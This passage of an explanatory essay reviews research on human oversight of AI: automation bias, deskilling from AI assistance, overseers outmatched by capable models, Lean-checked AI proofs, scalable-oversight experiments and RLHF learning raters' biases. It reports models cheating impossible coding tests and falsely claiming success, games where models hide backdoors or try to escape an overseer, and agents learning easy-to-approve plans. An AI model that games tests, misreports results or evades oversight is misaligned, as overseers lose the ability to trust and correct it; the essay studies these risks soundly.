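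Despite the warning, people followed the generic AI about as readily as the fair one. Working alone, they had tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women, but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, they favoured men and Germans, so human review did not remove the AI's discrimination.

Yet these people did not defer much to the AI. Even when it rated one applicant two grades higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The fair AI shifted the average decision, but it did not make individual overseers less prejudiced. Those who said they preferred men or Germans were more likely to choose them, and this tendency was equally strong with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI.

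The payments make these results harder to interpret. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, whether fair or generic, so someone who accepted a discriminatory recommendation may have been trying to make money. This conflict is realistic, since participants in follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. The experiment also can't show whether people would have spotted the discrimination themselves, because the researchers had told them which AI could discriminate.

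### Why people miss errors

Researchers commonly give four explanations for missed errors: people can't stay alert for long, thorough checking takes more effort than it seems to be worth, the AI's answer anchors their judgement, and its output looks plausible. The experiments support these explanations to different degrees.

In the coding study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. A visible failure seems to have made participants more alert, but only until they saw correct code again. However, the 11 cases came from just six people, and overall, participants were no better at fixing silent defects after a visible failure than before one. To isolate the effect of alertness, an experiment would need to vary how many correct outputs in a row come before each error.

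The evidence on the time and effort of checking is mainly correlational. *Check the box!*, an experiment on AI-assisted hiring, found that the quality of people's decisions depended on how thoroughly they verified the AI's output. Participants in the coding study spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the defect after they found it. Neither finding shows how much more carefully people would check if checking were quicker or better paid.

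Anchoring has been tested most directly. If people miss errors because the AI's answer affects how they examine the evidence, they should do better when they examine the evidence first, but the heart-sound participants did not. They judged well until they saw the AI's advice, so they went wrong when choosing between its answer and their own. Schlicker and colleagues' explanation, that participants trusted the AI's record more than their own ears, fits this result better than anchoring does. Anchoring may still matter when people have no independent answer, as with the programmers.

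The most common explanation for why people miss chatbots' mistakes is that fluent, confident wording may hide weak content. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a reasonable concern but found no study that tested it directly. The coding study comes close, since participants readily recognised faulty code when the automatic checks failed. But those failures came with a comment that identified the problem, so the comparison is stronger evidence that clear warnings help than that good presentation misleads people.

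Explanations don't reliably help people notice when an AI's advice is wrong. In a study described by Physician's Weekly (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians to judge the likely causes of acute respiratory failure in nine written cases. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, predictions from a systematically biased AI lowered the clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points. When the AI also explained its predictions, accuracy still fell by about nine points.

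### What short experiments leave out

None of these experiments followed people who had trained to oversee a particular AI and then worked with it for months. Such practice might help a good deal. In the coding study, participants saw the results of their first three solutions before starting the other three, and their catch rate rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often as before but were better at recognising defects. Some of the improvement may have come from wariness about the experiment itself, since one participant began to suspect "a trap in the questions". A single session can't show whether such gains last, or whether years of relying on an AI would weaken the skills needed for checking.

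The experiments also contained far more errors than a useful AI would normally make. A third of the coding tasks had silent defects, and the mammogram suggestions were wrong 30% of the time after the first ten. If people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, as the students looking for cancerous blood cells did, these catch rates overstate what people would catch in everyday work. Fatigue and time pressure would probably lower the rates further. However, the heart-sound participants could not examine the patient and their mistakes would have harmed nobody, so doctors with real patients might catch more. The comparisons within each experiment, such as between the same clinicians with and without an AI, are therefore a better guide to real oversight than the catch rates.

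Studies that plant errors with a known right answer also leave out much of what overseers do. In *Beyond Correctness*, Shakiba and Chaffey (2026) studied journals in which 145 software engineering students recorded how they used AI in their coursework. The students reported stepping in 172 times. In 74% of these cases, the output didn't suit the project, for example because it was too generic or too complicated. Only 17% involved a factual, technical or formatting error. The journals can't show what share of problems the students caught, because nobody knows which ones they missed.

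## Does relying on AI wear away the skill needed to check it?

In several of the experiments on catching errors, experienced people caught more than beginners. They had gained that experience by doing the work themselves, and AI now does much of it. An organisation that relies on experienced staff to check its AI may lose their skill over time without replacing it.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants. Operators must take over when the automatic system fails, but they learned to control the plant by controlling it every day, which the automatic system now does.

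An experienced operator changing a plant's output by hand reaches the new level smoothly in a few actions. A beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has only been monitoring the plant may handle it like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often. Bainbridge argued that people learn how a plant behaves only by acting on it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute.

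When the operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong and the usual actions may not work. The operator then needs more skill than normal but has less, and also knows less about what the plant is doing at that moment. People who ran plants by hand would arrive up to half an hour early to get a feel for the process, but an emergency may allow no time for that.

Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of the early 1980s depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. Nevada's current referees have written rulings themselves, but a referee hired after the drafting tool arrives may never write one from scratch. If the argument is right, skilled people will get worse and newcomers will never become skilled.

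### Losing an existing skill

The best-known evidence that AI erodes professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancerous. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, and switched it on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the system was introduced with 648 done without AI in roughly the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

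The share of examinations that found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not remove the difference.

The fall may have had other causes, however. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the extra workload might explain the result. The fall was also largest at the two centres with the highest initial rates, and those rates would probably have moved closer to the average anyway.

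The colonoscopies that did use AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. This is also lower than the rate before AI was introduced, although after adjustment the difference could be due to chance. The data fit two explanations. Randomised trials generally find that AI raises detection, so workload or a change in patients may have lowered the rate for everyone. Alternatively, Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already suffered from using AI.

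Even if AI caused the fall, three months is a short time to lose a skill built over an average of 27.6 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. That would be a change in attention, which might recover faster than a lost skill.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, looked for lasting harm by following 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of AI. Across 5,013 colonoscopies, they measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm wide. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% after they stopped. After adjustment, that last rate was no different from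 their starting rate.

For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval rules out a relative fall as large as Budzyń and colleagues' central estimate, but not a smaller one. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice in the last phase than in the first, and that extra practice could have hidden a loss of skill.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that unaided performance may suffer only while doctors are still using AI for other patients. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence against this in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*. At a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, adenoma detection did not decline in the examinations without AI. However, improvement from three years of practice could have hidden a loss here too.

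Adenoma detection may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese results, notes that examinations without AI found invasive cancer more than twice as often as those with it. The letter suggests that AI draws doctors' attention to trivial growths. In the Polish study, unaided colonoscopies found almost the same number of advanced adenomas per examination before AI was introduced (0.062) as after (0.063), so the fall in detection may have been mainly in less dangerous growths.

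Evidence from aviation suggests that some skills last longer than others without practice. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. Checking an AI's work usually depends on this kind of thinking rather than on manual skill.

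### Never acquiring the skill

Researchers can't easily assign half of a group of experienced professionals to years of AI use, but they can run shorter experiments with learners. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half had a chat assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, that tested whether they could find errors in code, read it and understand the library's main ideas.

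In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) had computing students write three short programs using either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had adults solve fraction problems with or without AI for part of a 15-minute session, then took the AI away. In both studies, people who had used AI did worse without it.

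| Study | Participants | Test without AI | Score after using AI | Score after working without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 developers | Quiz on the new library | 50% | 67% |
| Bergh and colleagues | 55 students | Recall of their programming tasks after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 585 adults | Three fraction problems | 71% | 77% |

The developers' quiz is the most relevant to oversight. According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the gap was largest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think the developers without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them. If so, a tool that prevents beginners' mistakes also removes some of their practice at recognising mistakes.

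The students who used ChatGPT wrote better programs, scoring 89% against the other group's 69%, so a teacher who marked only the code would have judged them the stronger group. Both groups forgot about the same amount over the next 48 hours, so the ChatGPT users seem to have learned less to begin with rather than forgotten it faster. But the test measured only what students remembered, so it doesn't show whether they could have found a bug.

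The fractions result is harder to classify, because participants had to solve at least one simple fraction problem beforehand to be included. Those who used AI may have missed some practice or lost patience with working unaided. The harm was concentrated among the 61% who said they mainly asked the AI for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may have contributed, but the groups performed about equally well at the start.

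Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews other trials and distinguishes using existing expertise from developing new expertise. In the largest trial of school mathematics that Fan describes, with about 1,000 pupils, access to GPT-4 raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered later exam scores by 17%. In another trial, of 120 people, those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

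The evidence that AI can stop people learning a skill is stronger than the evidence that it erodes one they already have. Randomised trials in several subject areas support the first claim, but the second rests heavily on a before-and-after comparison that later studies haven't reproduced. Most of the trials were short, however, and Fan argues that nobody yet has the data to say whether AI is reducing skill across a whole population.

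### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". On their account, an agent produces plans and actions faster than its user can review them, and the user tires of approving requests and stops reading closely. Because the agent also does the underlying work, the user has fewer occasions to look for evidence or question an assumption. The user's judgement weakens, and they examine the next request even less carefully.

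Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers train agents on these careless approvals, the agents may learn to write confident, simplified plans that are easy to approve without checking.

Their paper is a review and an argument, with no new data. The trials with learners support the claim that people learn less when AI does the work. But none of the studies described above spent months following people who oversee agents to measure whether they caught fewer errors. The colonoscopy studies, which come closest, have conflicting results.

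Overseeing an AI also differs from handing work over to it, because examining a draft closely exercises some of the skills that checking requires. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, developers who had the AI write code and then worked to understand it averaged 86% on the quiz, well above the average for those who worked without AI. Developers who relied on the AI without engaging with the code averaged between 24% and 39%, depending on how they used it. These comparisons are weak because only 26 developers had AI, split across six patterns of use, but they suggest that inspecting an AI's work need not erode people's skills.

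AI can also teach directly. Fan describes a trial with 211 participants. Access to an assistant raised their scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains went mainly to people who asked for explanations. In the school mathematics trial, a version of GPT-4 that gave hints instead of solutions improved practice scores even more than the ordinary version, with no detectable harm to exam results. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), a trial with 54 people learning to program, the largest gains came from a system that didn't give complete solutions and let learners run and debug their own code. Everyone in that trial had some form of AI, so it can't show whether AI was better than none.

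These AI tutors taught people by leaving them work to do, whereas companies usually buy agents to reduce their staff's work. Mitchell and colleagues limit their claim to current ways of building and using agents, so the tutors' success doesn't contradict it. But that success is evidence against the idea that the damage is unavoidable.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but not impossible. Some developers do report learning from AI. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, 37% described using AI for work that had previously been beyond them. But these developers may now be checking code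 they could not have written, and the survey didn't test how well they check it.

### Practice, simulators and testing

Bainbridge suggested that operators should briefly control the plant by hand in each shift. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend regular work without AI, or moving people between assisted and unassisted versions of a task. The Polish centres already did something close to this, performing 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after it arrived. If AI caused the fall in detection, that much unaided work did not prevent it. The Japanese centre also performed examinations both with and without AI but saw no decline, so the evidence for rotation is mixed.

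Unaided work may help more if people find out how well they did. A doctor who overlooks a growth may not learn of it for years, if ever. A Nevada referee could occasionally write a ruling from scratch, then compare it with the AI's draft and a senior colleague's ruling. This would take longer than just switching the tool off, but it would show the referee what they had missed.

Teaching people an explicit method may also help them keep their skills. *Context-Specific Instruction* (2025) followed novice programmers through several debugging sessions and a three-week break. After the break, those without structured guidance slowed to 31 minutes per task, while two groups with some guidance held steady at 25 and 22 minutes. The study did not involve AI, and the guided groups' improvement over the sessions was not statistically significant.

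Bainbridge recommended simulators where hands-on control is impractical. A crude simulator can teach operators how a plant generally behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge wanted training to cover both set responses and general strategies for solving unfamiliar problems. Casner's results suggest that regular tests should be similarly broad, because a pilot who no longer notices a failed instrument could still pass a test of hand-flying alone.

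Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an AI agent's output and giving reviewers a break or retraining when they miss one. Bainbridge warned against a similar idea because operators would stop trusting a system whose failures had been artificially increased. An organisation could avoid this by testing people on old cases, separately from their normal work, but they would probably be more alert during a test and so perform better than in their daily work. The organisation would also need to test them without AI, since good assisted work can conceal poor understanding, as it did among the students using ChatGPT.

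All of this takes time that the AI was supposed to save. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene. People learning something new may lose less time by working without AI than it seems. In Shen and Tamkin's study, developers took about 23 minutes with AI and 25 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. But the assistant ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and beginners who work unaided will probably give up more time as agents become more capable.

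## What happens when the AI knows more than its overseer?

Practice and training help people catch mistakes that a skilled person would recognise. The experiments on catch rates used only such mistakes, because the researchers had to know the right answers. But AI systems have begun to produce work that even specialists can't judge by reading it.

An overseer who can't tell right outputs from wrong ones will override both at the same rate. Suppose an AI gets 10% of its yes-or-no decisions wrong, and the overseer reverses 5% of the decisions at random. Accuracy then falls from 90% to 86% on average, because most of the reversed decisions were right. The overseer would do better to approve everything, but then the oversight would achieve nothing.

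### The argument from a gap in competence

Many alignment researchers fear that overseers will increasingly find themselves in this position as AI improves. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers train AI systems partly on human judgements of their outputs, and people decide which outputs to act on. (Empirical)
2. People can correct an error only if they, or a test they have reason to trust, can detect it.
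3. AI systems will become so much better than their overseers at some tasks that the overseers can't tell whether an output is right. (Empirical)
4. The AI will still get some of those outputs wrong. (Empirical)
5. No trustworthy test will catch all of these errors before they do harm. (Empirical)
6. Therefore, some harmful errors will go uncorrected, and in training they will earn the same ratings as right answers.

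The premise that people can't correct errors they can't detect is almost self-evident, but the other premises could be false. Developers already rely less on human judgement where they can measure success automatically, for example when they train a model to write code that passes a set of tests.

Many developers expect AI to become more capable than its overseers. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plans on the assumption that nothing fundamental limits AI to human ability. They expect supervision to become harder as the gap between AI and human ability widens, especially when the AI works at great speed and scale, so their plan for very powerful systems does not rely on human overseers alone.

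An AI that knows more than its overseer may simply be right more often, just as patients benefit from doctors whose reasoning they can't follow. The gap in knowledge is harmful only if the AI also makes mistakes or misleads people. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites developers' own tests of two models from earlier in the year. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These results show that capable models sometimes present failure as success, but not that people would miss it, since the testers knew the tasks were impossible.

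### Checking can be easier than producing

Critics of the argument can reply that an overseer doesn't need to be able to do a task to check it. People who could never solve a sudoku can still confirm that a completed one is right. If most important work is like this, people can safely use AI systems that are far more capable than they are.

A mathematical discovery from July 2026 supports this reply. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space around each point. If it is a constant other than zero, the map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place. The conjecture was that the map can then always be reversed, which would mean that it never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart.

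Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that the company's Claude Fable model had helped to find:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The Jacobian determinant of this map is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Checking the three points takes only school arithmetic, and computing the determinant takes routine calculus.

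In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao called checking the counterexample "an extremely quick verification" but thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find such a map. All 1,329 possible non-constant terms of the determinant had to vanish, while each of the three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also confirmed the result with proof-checking software in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement. People could check the result without trusting the AI or understanding how it had found the map.

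But a proof of the same conjecture could be very hard to check. In November 2004, the mathematician Mel Hochster announced that Carolyn Dean had proved the two-variable case. In the announcement, which Agol (2004) forwarded under the title *lectures on Jacobian conjecture*, Hochster wrote that he had spent about 100 hours checking every detail because at least five incorrect proofs had already been published. "It is correct," he wrote. Yet Tao's post lists the two-variable case as still open, so the proof must have contained a flaw that an expert missed.

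### What a machine-checked proof leaves for people

Mathematicians can now hand much of this checking to a computer. In a formal proof, every step has been checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. A small program called the kernel rejects any step the rules don't allow.

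On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, no paper accompanied it because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At ten minutes a page, a mathematician would need about 20 years of full-time work to read one.

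The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem proved in the code exactly matches the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. One of them took less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's log, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

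Computers did nearly all of this work, but they couldn't confirm that the statement in Mathlib means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted that statement. *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, a Quanta Magazine article about an earlier AI proof, describes comparing the two meanings as the crucial part of verification that people must still do.

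A stated requirement can easily omit part of what its author meant. Suppose a programmer wants proof that a sorting program works, and asks for proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, so the proof would be valid even though the program is useless. The programmer also needed to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

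People can also assume that a formal proof covers more than it does. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, around 45% of them with some Lean code. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard advised readers to run several tests before relying on such AI-written code. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mastodon, Buzzard noted that for about 38 of 290 results, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code was only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the code passed Lean's check could easily have thought that the main result was confirmed.

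People must also trust the proof checkers. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving what it had been asked to prove, though Breitner hadn't seen one do so without being told to. Breitner's answer was a checker with a formal proof, relative to standard set theory, that it can't accept a false theorem. It was one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof.

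With these precautions, formal checking can be more reliable than expert reading. The classification of finite simple groups, a major theorem in algebra, took about a hundred mathematicians several decades and thousands of journal pages to prove. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues used AI agents to help turn the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean. They found a problem in one published argument and had to prove that part another way.

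Formal proof removes the need for a human expert to check each step of an argument. But it doesn't give anyone an understanding of the argument, and it works only when someone can state precisely what needs proving. Mathematicians can do this for the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody has defined a fair ruling or an honest AI with comparable precision.

### Tasks with no decisive check

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at Britain's AI Security Institute, distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, so experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, but some are still easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't say exactly how. The difficult cases are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

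Their example is a plan, popular among AI developers, to have AI agents do much of the research needed to make later AI systems safe. The agents and their human colleagues would run experiments and combine the results into an estimate of the chance that the next system is scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. If the chance looked low enough, the developer would deploy that system, which would then help assess its successor.

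Bowkis and colleagues argue that this plan could produce a convincing but badly mistaken estimate even if none of the agents is scheming. Writing the code for an honesty test is a fairly well-defined task, but deciding what the result implies about the system's honesty in other situations takes judgment. Reasonable experts may disagree, and they can't settle the disagreement by giving a powerful system the chance to cause a disaster and seeing what it does.

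Errors shared by several pieces of evidence can also mislead an overseer. Suppose ten tests each have a 50% chance of missing a scheming AI. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in 1,000. But suppose all ten rest on the same theory of how AI systems behave, the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and none of the tests works if it is wrong. The chance that all ten miss the AI is then about 10%, or 100 times higher. An overseer could check every test, find no mistakes, and still badly underestimate the risk.

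AI agents may make such overlaps more common, because copies of the same model share training data and habits of reasoning. Agents can also produce research faster than people can review it. An overseer could ask an agent to pick out the few most important papers, but would then have to trust the agent's judgement.

A common proposal is to split a hard question into easier ones that people can answer, then combine the answers. Bowkis and colleagues think this may help, but point out that some of the smaller questions will still be hard. For example, a person assessing a safety report might have to decide how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed small model reveals about a much larger one. Existing methods generally assume that one person can answer each smaller question clearly and correctly. If experts disagree about an answer, the difficulty remains in that smaller question. Splitting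 up the report is still useful if people judge the smaller questions more accurately than the whole report, but nobody knows how often they do. Even with accurate answers, someone has to combine them without counting shared evidence more than once.

The paper makes an argument without testing it, and its pessimism depends partly on how people discover mistakes. Physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues accept that science usually corrects itself this way, but fear that developers may discover a mistake about a powerful AI only after deploying it. Shah and colleagues are more hopeful about learning from experience. They expect AI's abilities to increase without large sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research that go into it, which would let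 developers find flawed assumptions by testing their methods on each new system. The disagreement is therefore about whether the mistakes that matter will show up in weaker systems. Gradual progress helps much less if the warning signs are too subtle for people to notice.

### When no single step looks wrong

An overseer may have good reason to think an argument is mistaken but be unable to find the mistake. Suppose an AI argues in 100 steps that a new battery design won't overheat. An engineer reads every step and considers each 99% likely to be right. If errors in the steps are independent, the probability that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The argument probably contains a mistake, but the engineer has no particular reason to object to any one step.

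Now suppose a second engineer has seen similar batteries catch fire and is sure that the conclusion is wrong, but can't say which step fails. Step 62 might use a formula slightly outside the temperature range where it holds, which only someone who had studied that formula would know. The AI may not be able to find the flaw either. The first engineer can't safely accept the argument, but rejecting every argument like it would mean rejecting sound ones too, because the engineer can't tell them apart.

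Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It threatens methods that reduce a long dispute to one small question for a person to settle, such as debate between two AI systems, one of the main proposals for helping overseers. These methods require someone to know which question to ask. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, note that Brown-Cohen and colleagues have analysed when debate-like procedures still work despite obfuscated arguments, so the problem need not defeat every version of debate.

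To be 99% sure of a 100-step argument about batteries, an engineer would need to be about 99.99% sure of each step, which is rarely possible. In mathematics, proof checkers such as Lean avoid this problem by checking every step to the same standard, and they can reach far higher reliability over millions of steps.

### Studying the gap before it arrives

To study how well people supervise an AI more capable than they are, researchers need a way to grade the results. Ajeya Cotra proposed a design known as sandwiching, which uses an AI that is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get good work out of the AI without expert help, and the experts then judge how well they did. A method that works for the non-experts might also work for experts who supervise an AI that has surpassed them.

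*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment in which people answered difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable language model. They did substantially better than either the model alone or they themselves did without it. Later reviews found this kind of complementarity to be uncommon. Language models were also far weaker in 2022 than they are today, and people who can work around one unreliable assistant may not cope with a model whose mistakes more closely match their blind spots.

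In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a weaker AI model in place of human supervisors. This model labelled examples, some of them wrongly, and the researchers trained a stronger model on those labels. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) reports that the stronger model could outperform its supervisor. One explanation is that it already had much of the relevant ability and learned from the labels which task to do, rather than simply copying the supervisor's mistakes.

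To measure success, researchers compare the student with a model of the same strength that learned from correct labels. Suppose, as an invented example, that the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the model with correct labels 80%. The student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and that model, but it still makes mistakes that correct labels would have prevented. Calculating this score, the share of the gap recovered, requires correct labels, which overseers will lack when AI surpasses every expert. According to Bowkis and colleagues, AI agents have since begun to run such experiments themselves and try to improve the score.

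Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how quickly oversight fails as the gap grows. They had language models play four games in which one side acts as overseer and the other tries to defeat it. They gave each model two ratings per game, one for each role, using the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is G and its opponent's is H, then:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

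An overseer has a 50% chance of success when its rating equals the system's, and about a 9% chance when its rating is 400 points lower. A gap in general ability may not produce an equal gap in a particular game, so Engels and colleagues estimated how each rating rose with the models' general ability. They measured general ability by a public ranking based on people's preferences between chatbots' answers. They then used the fitted lines to calculate how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 points above it in general ability.

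| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the secret enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The overseer gained almost nothing in Debate, even though its success rate was much higher there than in the other games, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. A chain makes each gap in ability smaller, but it fails if any step fails. Four steps that each work 90% of the time all work only 66% of the time. Engels and colleagues found that longer chains helped in games that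 favoured the overseer, while a single step was best in games that strongly favoured its opponent.

The 10% result in the coding game is less discouraging when examined in detail. Stronger models succeeded more often mainly because the hidden functions they wrote were more likely to work. When the functions did work, stronger models were no better at escaping detection. In debate, models with greater general ability were better judges but not better debaters, which suggests that investing in better judges could be worthwhile.

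None of the overseers in these games was a person, and the models misbehaved because they were instructed to. In the escape scenario, another model determined the outcome. We therefore can't use the percentages to predict how often people would lose control of a real system, though they suggest that some tasks favour overseers much more than others.

For tasks that are hard to judge, Bowkis and colleagues propose returning to Cotra's design, with experts grading how well non-experts supervise the work. They also suggest using research projects that finished after a model's training data ends, so that the researchers know the outcomes but the training data doesn't include them. Another possible test is to have mathematicians judge an AI's arguments in ordinary language and then use Lean to find out which conclusions had valid proofs. This could measure how well people judge arguments beyond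 any expert's ability, though success in mathematics might not carry over to questions that can't be stated precisely.

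## Can AI systems learn to exploit their judges' biases?

An AI can get bad work past its overseers even if it knows no more than they do. If overseers repeatedly make the same kind of mistake, and their ratings determine what the AI learns, training will favour outputs that benefit from the mistake. This can happen without any plan to deceive.

### How choices become a reward

Developers normally begin RLHF with a chatbot already trained on examples of good answers. They show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. Another model, called the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It then scores the chatbot's answers, and the developers adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

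The reward model has to turn choices into numbers. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give the standard formula:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and β is the "rationality parameter", which sets how consistently raters choose the answer with the higher reward. If β is 0, they choose at random. If β is 1 and they prefer A three times out of four, A's reward must be about 1.1 higher than B's. Developers usually use the same fixed β for all raters and questions, then look for the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

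The formula allows for raters sometimes choosing the answer with the lower reward, but it assumes that these mistakes are random. Suppose two answers are equally accurate and raters choose the more flattering one three times out of four. The formula has no term for flattery, so the reward model learns to score the flattering answer 1.1 points higher. Those points count as much toward the chatbot's reward as points for accuracy.

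### How a small slant grows

Suppose a chatbot's answers vary in quality with a standard deviation of 1 and in flattery with a standard deviation of 3, and that the two are independent and normally distributed. Raters score each answer by its quality plus half its flattery, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring of 100 answers. RLHF adjusts the model rather than picking single answers, but it also favours answers that score well.

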